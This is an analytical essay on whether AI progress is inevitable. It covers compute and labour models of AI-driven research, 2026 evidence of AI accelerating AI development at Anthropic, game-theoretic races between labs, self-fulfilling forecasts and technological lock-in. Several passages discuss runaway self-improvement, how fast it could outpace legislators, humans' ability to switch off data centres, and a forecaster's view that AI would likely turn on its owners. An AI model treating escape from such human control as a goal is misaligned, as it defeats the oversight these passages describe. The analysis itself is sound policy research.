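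World chip sales are an imperfect guide to one lab's research compute because a leading lab's share can grow. Labs also found a new use for their chips in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to these models. The compute model doesn't account for discoveries like this because it assumes that ideas arrive in proportion to experiments and averages out the years when researchers get lucky.

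Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A law covering only training runs above that size would have missed them. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are consistent if labs use most of their chips to find better methods, as the second equation assumes.

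### When AI supplies the researchers

People also do research, so Whitfill and colleagues add labour, L, in an appendix:

dA/dt ∝ (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ × A^(1−β)

The weight α measures how much labour matters compared with experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate it at 0.67 for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continues at that rate while compute growth halves, the time horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The time horizon then rises sevenfold over three years instead of sixfold, so adding human researchers barely changes the forecast.

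AI researchers could change it much more, because a lab can get more of them by improving its software. Suppose that AI can do all the research and the lab never buys another chip. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for L and holding E fixed gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(αλ − β).

A doubling of A therefore has two effects. It increases research output by a factor of 2^(αλ), and it makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. Progress feeds itself if the first effect is bigger, which requires

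r = αλ/β > 1.

The table shows what this means for a lab with a fixed stock of chips, assuming the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and β is 1.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten, a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 6 months | 16 months | 57 months | about 20 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | about 3 years |

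The 0.64 in the top row comes from Ho and Whitfill's estimates (0.67 × 0.95). At that value, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would keep making progress, but each doubling would take 28% longer than the last.

A value below 1 still leaves room for a large speed-up if the lab keeps buying chips. The number of AI researchers then grows with both chips and software efficiency, so

growth of A = 0.95 × (0.33g + 0.67 × (g + growth of A)),

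which gives growth of A ≈ 2.6g. In the original model it was 0.95g. The time horizon would grow about 1.85 times as fast as before, because training compute contributes g in both cases. After that it would settle down, and its growth would again be proportional to g. Halving compute growth would still halve progress, with more progress at stake.

In METR's simpler model, Kwa gives labour a much smaller weight, between 0.12 and 0.35, and assumes that AI's contribution to labour rises more slowly than software efficiency. Even when every parameter is set to the value in his ranges that most favours feedback, the equivalent of r is only about 0.8. Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative, but most of his simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, with chips and AI labour growing together. A forecaster can therefore expect very fast progress without believing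 that software alone will produce runaway growth.

### The compute bottleneck

Critics of runaway software progress argue that more AI researchers would mostly lengthen the queue for experiments, because computing power is limited. Whitfill and colleagues adopt a strict version of this view by leaving labour out of their main equation. This rules out a "software-only singularity" (software progress that feeds itself without extra hardware) by assumption, so their paper can't be evidence against one.

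The equation that includes labour gives AI researchers a larger effect on progress than it may appear to, because it has the Cobb-Douglas form, in which enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, and that AI multiplies labour by 100 while experiments stay the same. Research output then rises tenfold under Cobb-Douglas. The AI Futures Model assumes that the two inputs are slightly harder to substitute for each other, which gives about a sevenfold rise. If they are strong complements, like drivers and lorries, output might only double, and a million more AI researchers would add almost nothing.

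(For readers who know the economics, these are constant-elasticity functions with equal weights and a substitution parameter ρ of 0, −0.15 and −1. The second is the AI Futures Project's median.)

Kwa thinks the choice between the first two matters little, because in most of his simulations the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold. That is a good argument if the departure from Cobb-Douglas is small, but it doesn't address the case where labour and compute are strong complements.

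Defenders of a software explosion can also point out that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a lab can train a test model with half the compute, it can run twice as many tests on the same chips. In the equation, A then multiplies experiments as well as labour, and the condition for self-feeding progress becomes λ/β > 1. Ho and Whitfill's figure for λ/β is 0.95, which would put the industry very close to the threshold. The critics' best answer is that many ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so labs have to test them close to full size, and full-size models keep getting larger. If that is true, more efficient training lets a lab run bigger tests, but not many more of them.

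An r of 0.95 and an r of 0.64 imply very different futures. The difference between them depends on how small an experiment can be and still be informative. Labs could measure this by giving some teams far fewer chips than others and comparing what the teams discover. If any lab has run that trial, it hasn't published the result.

### What happened at Anthropic

In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues write that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The second view has become harder to hold. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

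That figure alone implies a modest speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, they would finish 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true gain could be much larger.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for an October assessment, which measured the results of the research using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had climbed an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too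 low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of AI progress. If compute and methods contributed equally before, and compute growth hasn't changed, methods must now improve three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling research output through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. The estimate refers to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold.

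Cotra's answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. With a weight of one-half, a 12-fold gain in labour makes overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. With Kwa's weights, it makes progress only 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. If experiments are the main bottleneck, then AI labour can't easily explain the whole doubling. The obvious additional cause is more compute for experiments, as Tadepalli proposed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but this doesn't rule out growth in compute for experiments.

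The staff's figure may also be too high. People find it hard to guess how long a job would have taken without help they now use every day. Less subjective measures give smaller numbers, though none of them measures the same thing:

- Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.
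- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 on speeding up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold gain is on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already provided, but it comes from a single task with an easily measured goal.

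Research also includes choosing what to work on, and AI is weaker at that. METR added some tasks that call for judgment to the evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). If AI speeds up everything except judgment, judgment will limit the pace, just as experiments might.

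In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data about real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Extrapolating METR's chart to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, while the companies' own figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. A gap in level wouldn't undermine the compute model, which is about growth rates. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts, which would matter for the model. Four months is a short period, though. Anthropic may also be ahead of both companies, so his data weaken the case for a general acceleration more than the case for one at Anthropic.

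Even if AI did double the pace of progress, that wouldn't show that the acceleration compounds. Cotra warns that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Without ever-faster growth in compute, the acceleration can compound only if r exceeds 1. In the steady case worked out above, where r is 0.64, progress also speeds up nearly twofold, but then the acceleration stops. We can't tell the two cases apart from the graph for 2026. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shows that the graph also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If the pace keeps rising in 2027 while compute growth stays the same, r is probably above 1.

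METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. This is the most direct evidence so far against the compute-bottleneck objection, but outsiders can't assess it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Chips, power and permission

If r is above 1, a lab could keep accelerating without more chips, but it would still need the chips it has for experiments and to run its AI researchers. Taking away half of those chips would cut the rate of progress by 43% to 50%, using Kwa's range for λ of 0.8 to 1. Without electricity, progress would stop. People could therefore still control self-feeding progress as long as they own the data centres and can switch them off.

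But they would have less time to act. In the table's row for r = 1.2, software is about 38 times as efficient after two years and 1,000 times as efficient eleven months later. A legislature that usually takes three years to pass a technology law could keep all its legal powers and still pass the law after most of the change had happened.

More efficient software also weakens any limit set as a number of chips. When software is 1,000 times as efficient, a lab can do with 1,000 chips what used to take a million. A data centre that fits in an office is also much harder for a government to find than one that draws as much power as a city. A cap set early therefore has to fall over time to keep constraining labs. This is true whether or not AI progress speeds up further progress, but the problem arrives much sooner if it does.

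Anthropic's safety policy shows how permission can depend on these calculations. It sets a threshold that is met when progress is running at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI's work, rather than extra compute, could plausibly be the reason. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published that judgment on 5 November, nearly four months later.

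## Allowing for competition and self-fulfilling forecasts

A lab can switch off its data centres, but its managers may not dare to while rivals keep theirs running. If every lab reasons this way, capability keeps rising, and an outsider who sees only the trend could mistake the effect of competition for a law of technology. Expectations can create the same impression, since investors who believe that a trend will continue may provide the money that sustains it. An analyst should allow for both causes and check whether an argument for inevitability shows that something will arrive, when it will arrive, or what form it will take.

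### Through the open door

Historians who reject determinism often say that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička borrows the military historian Alex Roland's version of this metaphor. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, by then Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, agreed that technology opens a door but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

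Groups can safely ignore a useful technology as long as all their rivals ignore it too. Once one group adopts it and grows richer or stronger, the others have to copy it or lose resources to that group. Eventually nearly everyone who is left uses the technology, including people who never wanted it. In 2015 Dafoe named this mechanism military-economic adaptationism.

The mechanism can explain why people adopt things that make them worse off. Dafoe points out that the typical person's health and welfare probably fell for a long time after the invention of farming. But farming feeds more people per square kilometre than foraging, so farmers could outnumber and displace their neighbours even if each farmer ate badly. Anyone who understood this could have predicted that farming would displace foraging, but not when, since farming took roughly three thousand years to spread from Greece to Britain.

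Competition also explains only part of a technology's form, because it selects only the features that help a group win. Those features vary from one contest to another, as they did for guidance technology in missiles and airliners. Competition can spread a technology only if its adopters survive it. If an AI system were likely to ruin the first country to build it, other countries that saw this happen would have no competitive reason to build it too.

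Dafoe adds that societies sometimes resist attempts to change their course. For example, Germany and Japan returned to their prewar growth paths within about a decade of the Second World War. AI progress might rebound similarly after a pause if chips and ideas had piled up in the meantime. A two-year pause could then delay later systems by much less than two years.

### "Someone else will get them first"

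Long before today's AI labs existed, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that if technology can produce greater-than-human intelligence, it will. He expected competition to keep progress going even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. In his view, advances in automation bring such economic or military advantages that forbidding them by law "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

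This is a good argument against a ban by one country alone, though a country in the lead could still gain some time, as a leading lab could. The argument is weaker against a ban by all governments, because "someone else" would then have to hide from all of them. Hiding may have seemed easy in 1993, but it is harder now that leading labs need enormous data centres. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo argued that about 99% of the world's AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare.

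Vinge based his timing on trends in computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought people had more influence over the form it took than his talk of inevitability suggests. He compared the process to an avalanche, which small things can start and perhaps guide, and recommended more work on teams of people and computers. He also thought competition would favour dangerous designs, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable.

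### Inventors working in parallel

Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Ten years later, Charles Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Determinists conclude that an invention arrives once the conditions for it are in place, no matter who is working on it.

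A small calculation shows what this evidence supports. Suppose ten teams are working on a problem and each has a 20% chance of solving it in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If one team gives up, the chance that anyone succeeds falls only to 87%, so no single team matters much. But if all ten lose most of their funding and each team's chance drops to 2%, the overall chance falls to 18%. Simultaneous invention therefore strongly suggests that individual inventors are replaceable, but it is only weak evidence that money and policy don't affect the date.

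As in electric power, the inventors were also working on problems that an existing industry wanted solved. Bell and Gray were both trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies would have paid well for. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out inventions that were possible for centuries before anyone thought of them.

Societies that had no contact with one another make a better test. People in the Americas developed farming, cities and empires without help from Europe or Asia, which suggests that some technologies are hard to avoid. But the Inca governed millions of people without a writing system of the usual kind, and Mesoamericans put wheels on small figurines but apparently not on carts. *No True Scotland* accepts that the recent past may teach us more, but argues that none of the standard criteria for excluding earlier societies like these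 is defensible. If we include them all, we find a lot of convergence and some large gaps.

### The argument that AI's future is settled

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett combine these arguments in *The Future of AI is Already Written* (2025). They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, and all came from Epoch AI, according to Fortune. They cite simultaneous inventions and isolated civilisations as evidence that nature largely sets the order in which people discover technologies. The essay also calls the choice between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them a false one. It argues that full replacement is so much more useful that somebody will build it, and that people can only decide whether to hurry it along.

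The claim about arrival is plausible. If a machine can do a whole job more cheaply than a person, some firm will want it, and its competitors will feel the pressure that Dafoe describes. It is less clear that such machines must take over every job. Autopilots have handled most of a long flight for decades, but regulators still require two pilots on a large airliner. Such rules can last if they bind every competitor in a market equally.

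The founders also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, advises readers to ask who benefits if people believe a prediction. The founders' interest is a good reason to check the essay's evidence carefully, though the conclusion could still be right.

Erdil's own forecasts leave the date of full automation very uncertain. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both nevertheless agreed that civilisation needs "a plan that actually makes sense", which suggests they think some of the future can still be changed.

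### A race between two labs

Labs may hold back even when they compete. Suppose two labs, A and B, are competing to build a very capable system, which is worth 100 to the winner. Each can race or hold back. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it is sure to win. Racing can also cause a disaster, in which case the prize is destroyed and each lab loses 100. The chance of disaster is zero if both hold back, 10% if one races and 20% if both race, because then neither has time to test carefully.

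A lab that races alone can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. The other lab gets no prize but shares the risk, so it can expect −10. If both race, each can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | −10, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, −10 | 20, 20 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does (80 rather than 50 if B holds back, and 20 rather than −10 if B races), and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 20, although both would prefer the 50 they would each get if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

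Now make the technology more dangerous, with a 30% chance of disaster if one lab races and 40% if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | −30, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, −30 | −10, −10 |

A should hold back if it expects B to hold back, since 50 is better than 40, and race if it expects B to race, since −10 is better than −30. Both labs holding back and both labs racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these payoffs, a lab should race if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above one in three.

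If the chance of disaster when both labs race rises to 60%, each lab's expected payoff when both race is −40. Holding back is then better even if the rival races. So the same two labs, with the same prize, can face three different situations, depending on how dangerous they think racing is. In this example, mutual restraint becomes stable when the chance that a lone racer causes a disaster exceeds 25%.

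This explains much of the disagreement about whether a race with China is unavoidable. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that AI will be much more dangerous to the country that owns it than nuclear weapons are. He thinks AI would more likely than not turn on us under current conditions, a probability far above the threshold in the example. Someone who puts the risk at 5% will see the same rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma.

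Politicians sometimes hold both pictures at once. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army. He then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate this kind of AI and said "We cannot let this happen" (U.S. Congress, 2025). His warning gives a reason to win the race, even though the clip suggests that nobody should. Beall (2025) told the same committee that America is in two AI races with China, and that the one people understand is for commercial dominance. An analyst should give each race its own payoffs, because a country can want to win a contest over chips and software even if it would gain nothing from being the first to build a superintelligence it cannot control.

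Restraint can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if the labs face the same choice many times, for instance with every new generation of models. Suppose that each lab can see what the other did, and will always race from then on if the other races once. With the first table's payoffs, holding back is worthwhile if a lab values the next round at least half as much as the current one. Penalties for racing also work if the expected penalty is more than 30, which is what a lab gains by racing while the other holds back. Neither repetition nor penalties help if the labs can't see what their rivals are doing. Repetition also fails if the first winner gains a permanent lead, because there is then no next round.

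### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

In the second table, a forecast can change the outcome without changing the technology. If a respected forecaster convinces A that B will race, A races, B races in response, and the forecast comes true. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička retells Merton's example of a bank whose customers wrongly believe it is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

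Economic models can have similar effects. Jedlička cites MacKenzie's work on performativity, the idea that a model can help bring about what it describes. MacKenzie's main example is the 1973 Black-Scholes formula for pricing options (rights to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed now). At first, prices on the new options exchange in Chicago often differed from the formula's results. Traders then took sheets of these results onto the trading floor, bought options that looked cheap by comparison and sold ones that looked expensive, and market prices moved closer to the formula.

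After the stock market crash of October 1987, option prices moved away from the formula's predictions again, because traders now paid extra for protection against sudden falls. MacKenzie suspected that some investment funds had deepened the crash with a selling strategy based on the same theory. If he was right, use of the theory first made the formula more accurate and later made it less accurate.

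### Money that follows the curve

When investors expect extra compute to keep improving AI models, they pay for a bigger training run. The bigger model performs better, which confirms the expectation, and investors pay for the next one. Chipmakers and power companies build for the demand they expect, which makes the next run easier to supply, much as the chip industry's roadmap let suppliers prepare for machines that didn't yet exist. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of imminent human-level AI sustains this investment.

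For a forecast of AI progress to fulfil itself, the people with money have to believe it. Labs kept scaling up current approaches even though 76% of the nearly 500 AI researchers in a 2025 survey cited by the institute thought this was unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most tasks).

But belief alone can cause a bank run, whereas a forecast of AI progress comes true only if bigger models also work. Suppose that a model's test score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If confident investors quadruple compute every year, the score rises by 6 points a year. If they lose confidence and compute grows by only 20% a year, it rises by 0.8 points. Both the 10 points per tenfold increase and the 6 points a year would look like steady trends on a graph, but the first is a technical regularity, while the second also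 depends on investors' confidence. Dafoe said in his interview that scaling laws seem to let us predict both how large models will be and how capable. These are separate predictions, and predicting size means predicting how much investors will spend.

An analyst can separate the two effects by looking for cases where spending and results diverge. A sharp rise in interest rates would make data centres more expensive to build without changing how models learn. If yearly progress then slowed while the gain from each tenfold increase stayed the same, spending had been determining the rate of progress. A very expensive model that disappointed would also help separate the effects. If investors then cut their spending, they would be responding to results, but if they paid for an even bigger model, they would be acting on faith that progress would continue.

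The gain from extra compute could be partly an illusion if labs tuned their largest models to well-known tests. A good check is to compare models from different companies on new tests that none of them had seen. The Llama and Qwen models, which come from rival companies, improved with compute at much the same rate, so the regularity is probably real, although we can't infer from it how much compute anyone will buy.

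### Believing that the race is already on

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Anyone who is sure that somebody will build AGI has a strong reason to build it first, and rivals who see them hurry become more certain that it is coming. Fisher and Severini trace the argument back to Vinge, who treated competition as a reason to expect superhuman AI, and they count his prediction among the causes of the race.

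Fisher and Severini base this on their reading of what technologists have written, so it is a plausible account of motives but doesn't measure how much faster anyone has gone as a result. The example of the two labs suggests that the effect should matter most in situations like the second table, where what each lab believes about the other decides the outcome. In the first table, each lab races whatever it believes, so talk of inevitability changes nothing. If racing is so dangerous that a lab should hold back even when its rival races, convincing it that the rival will race shouldn't make it race too.

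Some critics conclude that people should stop talking about AGI as if it were coming, because they think such talk leaves citizens unable to imagine anything else. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that giving people "a naive model of what's possible" does them no favours. If competition will defeat a campaign against some technology, the campaigners would do better to put their effort where it can have a lasting effect. Both sides have a point. A forecaster can describe the competitive pressure accurately and also say which agreements or penalties would remove it, but forecasters often leave out the second part.

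### A warning that might defeat itself

A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a warning about AI leads to a slowdown that stops the warning from coming true. In 1954 several economists showed that a public forecast can often be accurate even if readers respond to it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that labs will build superintelligence by a certain date if nobody publishes a forecast, and that alarmed governments respond to a published forecast by cutting the chance by half the forecast figure. A forecaster who publishes 60% will bring the chance down to 30%, making the forecast too high. One who publishes 40% will be exactly right, since 60 − 40/2 = 40. AI forecasters can't do this calculation because, as with b in the toy equation, they know neither the size nor the sign of the response.

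*AI 2027* is the best-documented case so far. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation", and, in a footnote, that they hoped it would not come true. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

When an interviewer asked Vance in 2025 whether the government might need to pause AI, he said he didn't know, and worried that China might continue if America stopped. Some readers took this as proof that the warning had failed, because even a worried official cited competition with China. Others were delighted that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. In the terms of the second table, Vance seems to have accepted that there was some danger but still expected China to race.

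In July 2026 the forecasters changed their approach and published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which they called a recommendation and "*not* a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team gives this plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other towards superintelligence (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

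This shows that the scenario attracted attention at the highest level, but not that it slowed anything, and eighteen months after publication its lead author still saw a race. A law or company decision would be better evidence if the people behind it said that *AI 2027* had changed their minds. The AI Now Institute thinks such warnings do harm, because they make AI systems seem all-powerful and encourage the idea that America must keep them from China. One critic of *AI 2027* likewise complained that its assumptions would make an excellent pitch to OpenAI's investors. The scenario could easily have led some readers to favour a treaty and others to favour a bigger data centre, and nobody has measured which group was larger.

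### What belief can't pay for

Many technologists would reply that investors' expectations can't keep a trend going if further progress is physically impossible or customers won't pay for it. The AI Now Institute gives an example from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative. Officials believed in the promise of AI and feared that Japan would dominate it, but the programme failed even by its own standards. Belief doesn't guarantee customers either, and Véliz points out that glasses with hidden cameras have flopped before.

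Investors' confidence can also substitute for revenue only for a limited time. If a lab spends $10 billion on compute this year and triples the amount every year, it will need $810 billion in the fourth year from now and over $7 trillion in the sixth. Investors might fund the first few increases on trust, but after that customers have to pay for most of them. So expectations can't remove a technology's limits, but they can change how quickly an industry reaches them and perhaps which technology it tries first.

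The reply is correct but less useful for forecasting than it sounds, because nobody can tell from the curve where the limit is. Vinge at least said that if he was wrong, he would expect hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because people could no longer design more complex machines. Other forecasters have confidently put a limit in the wrong place. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in 2005 and expected use to settle at around 72% of the population. In the United States, it has since reached about 92% and is still rising.

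## Judging when a technology is locked in

Expectations and competition may stop driving a technology if investors lose confidence or rivals reach an agreement. Lock-in is harder to undo, because it can keep people using a technology long after they stop thinking well of it. An analyst judging whether AI's path is still open has to assess how locked in it is, which varies from one part of AI to another.

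### How a small lead becomes permanent

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents a simple model of how lock-in begins. Suppose designs A and B are competing to replace an old machine. Buyers arrive one at a time as their old machines wear out, choose whichever design is worth more to them, and keep it. Half of them are natural A-buyers, who value A at 8 and B at 5. The other half have the opposite tastes. Every earlier buyer of a design adds 0.1 to its value for everyone, because its makers learn from experience.

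An A-buyer therefore compares

8 + 0.1 × (earlier buyers of A) with 5 + 0.1 × (earlier buyers of B)

and switches to B once B leads by more than 30 buyers. In the same way, natural B-buyers switch to A if A gets that far ahead. From then on everyone buys the leading design, and its lead grows with every sale.

Before that point, each new buyer is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. On average it takes 961 buyers (31²) for one design to get 31 ahead. Each design starts with a 50% chance of winning. If A gets 10 ahead, its chance rises to 66%, and at 20 ahead it is 82%. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes, but not the order in which they would arrive, could predict that one design would take the whole market but couldn't predict which design it would be.

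A government that prefers A can influence the result cheaply at the start. A subsidy worth 1 to each buyer of A raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 66%. But once B leads by 200 sales, even buyers who naturally prefer A value B at 17 more than A, so the same subsidy has no effect. The subsidy needed to change their choice grows by 0.1 with every further sale of B.

None of this happens if a design gets worse as it becomes more popular. For example, builders use the best sites for hydroelectric dams first, so each new dam tends to cost more and other power sources keep a share of the market. Lock-in can also fail if designs stop improving early. If experience can never add more than 2 points to a design, it can't overcome a 3-point difference in taste, and both designs survive.

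In this example neither outcome is a mistake, since each design suits half the buyers. Arthur also considered a case in which everyone has the same tastes and the market settles on the worse design. Design A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 point for every ten sales, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 points for every ten. Each buyer in turn picks A, although B would have been better for everyone after 30 sales. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert reports an objection by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis that a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later. This works only if somebody owns the better design and can foresee how good it will become. Arthur (1989) points out in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that foresight can also make matters worse, because buyers may choose whatever they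 expect others to choose.

### A reactor from a submarine

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Puffert summarises a 1990 history by the economist Robin Cowan, who argued that this design won because of temporary circumstances. Engineers had developed it for submarines, and during the Cold War the United States rushed it into civilian use because showing the world a peaceful use of nuclear technology mattered more than finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it became the sensible choice for each new station, even though other designs might have done better with equal development.

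In Arthur's terms, the US Navy was an early buyer with unusual preferences. It needed a reactor that would fit inside a hull, which power companies don't need, and its orders gave the design a head start.

Unlike the buyers in Arthur's model, power companies didn't know what each nuclear design was worth when they chose. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), two manufacturers lost heavily on 14 "turnkey" plants, which they had sold ready to run. The low prices misled many power companies about what a plant would cost, and they ordered more without the same protection. The industry had ordered most of the American plants that exist today by the time the earliest commercial plants produced real figures for construction and operation.

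Cowan's case is hard to prove because nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers. They might have been better, or they might have had expensive faults that only a large fleet would reveal. Canada and Britain also kept building other types for decades, so the American lead didn't determine which design every country used. Nor did lock-in guarantee that the industry would grow. American power companies ordered almost no reactors for decades after the late 1970s, but nearly all the ones they already had were still light-water reactors.

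### What would prove that lock-in does harm

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters this way in 1873 to stop the typing bars of an early machine from jamming, a problem later typewriters didn't have. The economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY became the standard because typing schools and manuals taught eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave learners a reason to train on the same machines. The Dvorak keyboard, which its supporters considered much faster, arrived in the 1930s, but few people adopted it.

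Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. A 1944 US Navy study found that typists who retrained on Dvorak became up to 75% faster, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Liebowitz and Margolis found serious flaws in that study, and in a 1956 government test QWERTY did at least as well as Dvorak. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most, while the design expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%.

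The size of the advantage matters because retraining takes a lot of time. Suppose it takes 100 hours and someone types for two hours every working day. A 4% advantage saves about five minutes a day, so it takes five years to recover the training time. With a 75% advantage, it would take under six months.

The rebuttal is convincing that QWERTY does little harm, but less convincing about how it became the standard. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that manufacturers could have taught typing on their own keyboards, but Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that this happened when it mattered. QWERTY therefore seems to be locked in, quite possibly by accident, without doing anyone much harm.

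British coal wagons, which were still small and antiquated in the 1940s, are a better example of harmful lock-in. The historian Peter Scott calculated that replacing them with modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and many of them belonged to collieries. The law also required railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. After the Second World War the government nationalised the railways and the collieries, and the small wagons soon disappeared. Scott found that few customers had benefited from the convenience of small deliveries, which another historian, Van Vleck, had cited in the wagons' defence.

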